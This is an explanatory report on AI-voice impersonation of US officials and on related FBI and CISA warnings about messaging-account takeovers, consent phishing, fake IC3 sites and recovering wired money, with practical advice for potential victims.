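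After the Rubio impersonation, the State Department told its diplomatic posts to warn outside partners about similar attempts, according to eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat*. A warning makes recipients more careful but does not help them recognize a real message.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Rubio on 14 July 2025 to ask what the State Department was doing to prevent further AI impersonations (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). He asked whether it planned "content authentication protocols", which are technical means of showing where a message came from. He also asked whether the department had an official procedure for checking whether messages that appear to come from senior foreign officials are real. He requested answers by 1 August.

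The department does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026, though it may have answered privately. Before the letter, an unnamed senior official said only that the department "continuously takes steps" to improve its cybersecurity, according to ABS-CBN's *Rubio imposter used AI to message high-level officials, reports say*.

On 8 September 2025, Krishnamoorthi (2025) wrote to the FBI and the director of national intelligence about another impersonation. His letter mentioned the one he had sent in July, but not any response to it. Someone had sent emails with spyware attached in the name of John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and press reports blamed a hacking group linked to Chinese intelligence. Krishnamoorthi feared that people would now treat the committee's real emails with "newfound skepticism".

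## How to protect accounts and what to do after a mistake

A recipient who believes a cloned voice loses nothing until they act on the message, for instance by sending the impostors an authentication code. The FBI warned in December 2025 that impostors can use a two-factor code, which an account asks for in addition to a password, to take over the account.

The code is usually a genuine one that the service sends to the account owner's phone when someone tries to log in. The impostor only has to persuade the owner to share it, and either a cloned voice or a well-written text may help. Someone who believes the voice but never shares codes will probably keep their account, though they could still give away money or confidential information.

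### Two ways into a messaging account

*Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes two ways attackers can get into an account on a messaging app such as Signal.

In a linked-device attack, the intruder poses as one of the target's contacts and sends a link or QR code. If the target follows it, the intruder's phone or computer is linked to the account and gains access to it. The account still works normally for the owner, so the clearest sign is an unfamiliar entry in the app's list of linked devices. In an account takeover, the intruder persuades the owner to give up a PIN and an authentication code. The owner then loses access, which makes the attack easy to notice.

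A linked device is better for spying because the intruder can keep reading messages until the owner checks the list of linked devices. After a takeover, the owner knows something is wrong, but the intruder can write to contacts from the real account without the owner seeing the messages.

It is unclear whether the FBI's December 2025 warning was about linking a device or taking over the account. "Sync their device" sounds like linking, but the March 2026 warning connects the codes with a takeover. A victim who has sent a code should therefore check the list of linked devices, even if the account seems to work normally.

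### The Russian campaign against Signal users

The March warning was about hackers associated with Russia's intelligence services who had broken into thousands of individual accounts worldwide. Their targets included current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. They mainly went after Signal accounts. The FBI and CISA stressed that the hackers had not broken the apps or their encryption. But encryption doesn't protect a conversation once one of the devices in it belongs to an intruder.

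Reuter (2026) reported in *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* that hackers had already messaged almost 14,000 accounts by January 2026, in what was probably the same campaign, and that Signal would change its app to warn users more strongly about phishing. Dividing the "thousands" of accounts that the hackers had entered by March by the 14,000 would not give a success rate, because the 14,000 only includes accounts contacted by January.

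The hackers posed as Signal's support service. In one message they claimed that a Samsung phone in the Ukrainian town of Drohobych had connected to the account. In another they asked for a verification code and added, "Don't tell anyone the code. Not even Signal employees." A real company might well give that advice, which presumably made the request look more authentic. According to the two agencies, real support services don't ask for codes in a chat or send links to "verify" or "restore" an account.

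By June the hackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, according to the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026). A recovery key unlocks the stored copy of a user's messages. With it, the hackers can read old private and group conversations and take over the account. In one message, they tell the target to switch on backups and then view the key, so even a user who had never kept a backup could end up making one for them. The FBI attributed the campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, embedded with its border guards, and to others working for the Russian military services.

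The FBI has not publicly tied this activity to the impersonation of US officials. Both target current and former officials, among others, and in both an intruder can use a stolen contact list to reach more people. But the Russian hackers pose as a support chatbot, and the sample messages the FBI published are all written. The campaign is relevant here mainly as evidence that requests for codes succeed on a large scale without a familiar voice.

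### Precautions

The FBI's advice on accounts comes down to a few habits:

- Keep two-factor authentication on. The FBI recommends it for every account that allows it and says never to disable it.
- Never pass on a code, PIN or recovery key. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA limited this to actions that the user "did not initiate", but the December 2025 rule is simpler and safer: never give a two-factor code to anyone by email, text or encrypted app.
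- Look through the linked devices regularly and remove any that are unfamiliar. CISA recommended this in November 2025, according to Tech Channel News' *CISA updates security guidance amid growing spyware and phishing tactics*.
- Don't give an associate's contact details to someone known only from online or phone contact. A single number may be enough for the impostor to approach the next target.

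Two-factor authentication mainly protects an owner whose password has leaked. It does much less for an owner who reads the code out to an impostor, and it doesn't stop consent phishing at all. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes people who, since late 2025, have posed as officials, media and other public figures on a messaging app and sent links to a supposed shared file. The link leads to a genuine permission screen from the target's email or cloud provider. If the target clicks "approve", an application the attacker controls can read and send the target's email.

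The attacker never needs the password, so changing it doesn't end the access. The owner has to revoke the application's permission in the account's security settings. The Russian hackers described in the Rubio cable tried a similar method with Gmail. The FBI's list of targets (prominent people, their families and their acquaintances) closely resembles the one in its December 2025 warning, so anyone who fits that description should check which applications, as well as which devices, have access to their accounts.

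The FBI and CISA also suggest setting sensitive messages to delete themselves after a while, so that an intruder who gets in later will find less to read. Officials first have to check that the law and their employer's record-keeping rules allow it.

### Senator Wyden's criticism

In mid-June 2025, after the first Wiles impersonation and the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, the FBI briefed more than 140 Senate staff members on mobile phone security. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, thought the advice was far too basic. According to Krebs on Security, he wrote to the FBI's director, Kash Patel, on 30 June that agents had mostly told staff to avoid suspicious links and attachments, stay off public wifi, turn off Bluetooth, update their software and restart their phones regularly.

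Wyden was worried about spyware, especially "zero-click" attacks, which infect a phone without any action by its owner. He wanted the FBI to recommend Lockdown Mode on Apple devices and Advanced Protection Mode on Android. Lockdown Mode turns off nonessential features that an attacker might exploit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also asked for briefings to cover blocking ads, disabling the advertising ID that makes a phone easier to track, and opting out of commercial data brokers.

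There is good evidence that Lockdown Mode helps. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, documented a case of Lockdown Mode stopping a zero-click attack on Apple devices. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that Lockdown Mode or Advanced Protection should be the default for members of Congress and their staff. The inconvenience seems modest. Krebs had used Lockdown Mode since its release in 2022 and could recall only some baffling notifications and one app that didn't work properly.

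But the impostors in the FBI's warnings rely on persuasion. Lockdown Mode won't stop a former governor from typing a code into a chat with a supposed Cabinet secretary. CISA cautioned in November 2025 that hardening a device is not enough against social engineering, Tech Channel News reported. None of the tips Wyden listed from the briefing concerned codes or calling back to verify a message. Advice on either would have been more useful against someone posing as Wiles.

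Some of his remedies could still help indirectly. An impostor needs a phone number to send the first text, and opting out of data brokers makes a private number harder to buy. If someone did hack Wiles's phone for her contacts, better security might have protected them, although nobody has publicly explained how the theft happened. Senior officials probably need both kinds of protection. CISA described attackers using both spyware and QR codes that link a device to the victim's account in a November 2025 alert, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025).

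As of early December 2026, the FBI does not appear to have replied publicly to Wyden. Its December 2025 warning mentions neither Lockdown Mode nor Advanced Protection Mode, but its June 2026 warning about Signal accounts refers readers to CISA's spyware alert.

### What to do after sharing a code, contacts or documents

Anyone who has wired money should call their bank before doing anything else. Everyone else should first stop replying, and the next step depends on what the impostor got.

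Someone who shared a code or PIN and can still use the account should open the list of linked devices and remove any they don't recognize. This cuts the intruder off from new messages, but the intruder keeps any messages or contacts already copied. An owner who is locked out should look for help in the app or on its official website, and ignore any "support" account that offers to fix the problem.

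The FBI and CISA warned that a stolen recovery key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the hackers might take over the new account too. The victim has to generate a new key in the app's settings. This prevents future downloads of the backup with the old key, but doesn't help if the hackers have already downloaded the backup. The victim should assume that they have, and tell the people whose private information it contains.

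If the impostor may have the victim's contacts, the victim should warn those people by phone, by ordinary email or in person. A warning sent from the compromised account could look like another trick, and the impostor might read it or answer the replies. The victim should also tell them that the next message may appear to come from the victim or from a mutual acquaintance. The FBI and CISA also advise checking group chat members for duplicate or fake accounts and verifying any suspicious ones outside the app.

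Someone who has sent a scammer a copy of their passport can't undo it. The FBI's warnings offer little advice on this, beyond a March 2026 suggestion to consider notifying local authorities about identity fraud. The victim can also ask the passport office whether to replace the passport, and freeze their credit so that a thief can't easily borrow in their name. An official should also tell their security staff, because a picture of a real passport could help an impostor pose as that official.

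Some victims will have given away information only in conversation. If a trade negotiator has discussed his government's position with a fake Cabinet member, removing a device or replacing a key won't help. He can only tell his colleagues exactly what he said, as quickly as possible, so that they can take it into account.

### Reporting, and the fake reporting sites

The FBI asks victims of the impersonation campaign to contact their security officials and file a complaint with IC3. A useful complaint covers how the contact began, the names, numbers and accounts the impostor used, what the impostor asked for and what the victim provided. It is best to take screenshots before blocking the sender, particularly if the messages are set to delete automatically.

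Victims also need to make sure they are dealing with the real IC3. The FBI warned about copies of the IC3 website in September 2025, and in July 2026 it described how scammers use them against people who have already lost money. In one variant, after a victim tells the scammers he is going to report them, someone posing as an FBI agent sends him a link on Facebook Messenger to "update" his complaint. It is therefore wiser not to tell the impostor about a report.

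Scammers use deepfake videos to promote a copy of IC3's site. The fake site's complaint form asks only for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss, and every other link on the site leads back to its home page. The real form asks for much more. Anyone who searches for IC3's site instead of typing its address should avoid "sponsored" results.

IC3 never contacts people directly or asks for payment to recover lost funds. FBI field staff or other police officers may get in touch if they need more information, so a call from an agent may be real, but the victim should check by calling the field office. Almost everyone who reported scammers posing as IC3 said the scammers had offered to recover their money or claimed to have already recovered it. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, put 2025 losses from recovery scams of all kinds at about $1.4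 billion, from more than 10,500 complaints.

### Getting wired money back

A victim who has wired money should immediately ask the bank to recall the transfer and request a "hold harmless letter" or letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns the funds. The victim should then file an IC3 complaint that lists the names and account numbers of both parties, the two banks and their countries, and the date, currency and amount of the transfer. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury Department's financial intelligence unit, says the chances of recovering the money are best if the victim reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours. Victims shouldn't contact FinCEN themselves, since it acts on referrals from law enforcement.

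IC3's Recovery Asset Team can then ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, in a process the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If the money has moved to a second account, the team can try to freeze it there. For transfers abroad, the team works through FinCEN and foreign authorities. The table shows 2025 results from the FBI's annual report and *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The international figure for attempted theft is the total minus the domestic amount.

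| 2025 | Domestic | International | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,574 | 326 | 3,900 |
| Attempted theft | $833 million | $331 million | $1.16 billion |
| Frozen | $507 million | $172 million | $679 million |
| Share of money frozen | 61% | 52% | 58% |

The impostors in the December 2025 warning asked for transfers to overseas banks, so the international column applies. Both 52 and 58 percent are shares of dollars, which a few large cases can dominate, so neither is an individual victim's chance of getting money back. Suppose nine people each lose $10,000 and recover nothing, while a company loses $1 million and a bank freezes $650,000 of it. The "success rate" would be about 60 percent, although only one victim in ten had any money frozen. The average international case in 2025 involved about $1 million, while the average loss across all IC3 complaints was $20,699.

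The FBI also selects the cases by forwarding only complaints that are complete and meet certain thresholds, which it doesn't specify in its *International Kill Chain Process*. IC3 received more than a million complaints that year, compared with the 3,900 cases, but many of those complaints did not involve a bank transfer.

Frozen money does not always return to the victim. The 61 percent "recovery rate" in the FBI's domestic summary is the amount frozen divided by the amount lost. For money sent abroad, FinCEN counts the amounts stopped and recovered separately. Its program helped to stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Some of the difference may still be on its way back through foreign courts and banks.

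Filing a complaint with IC3 is still worthwhile, and the FBI asks victims to do it whatever the amount. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a thief who had posed as their lawyers by email. They told their bank, and their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank but could not reach it. After the buyers filed with IC3, its team asked the receiving bank to freeze the money, and the bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.
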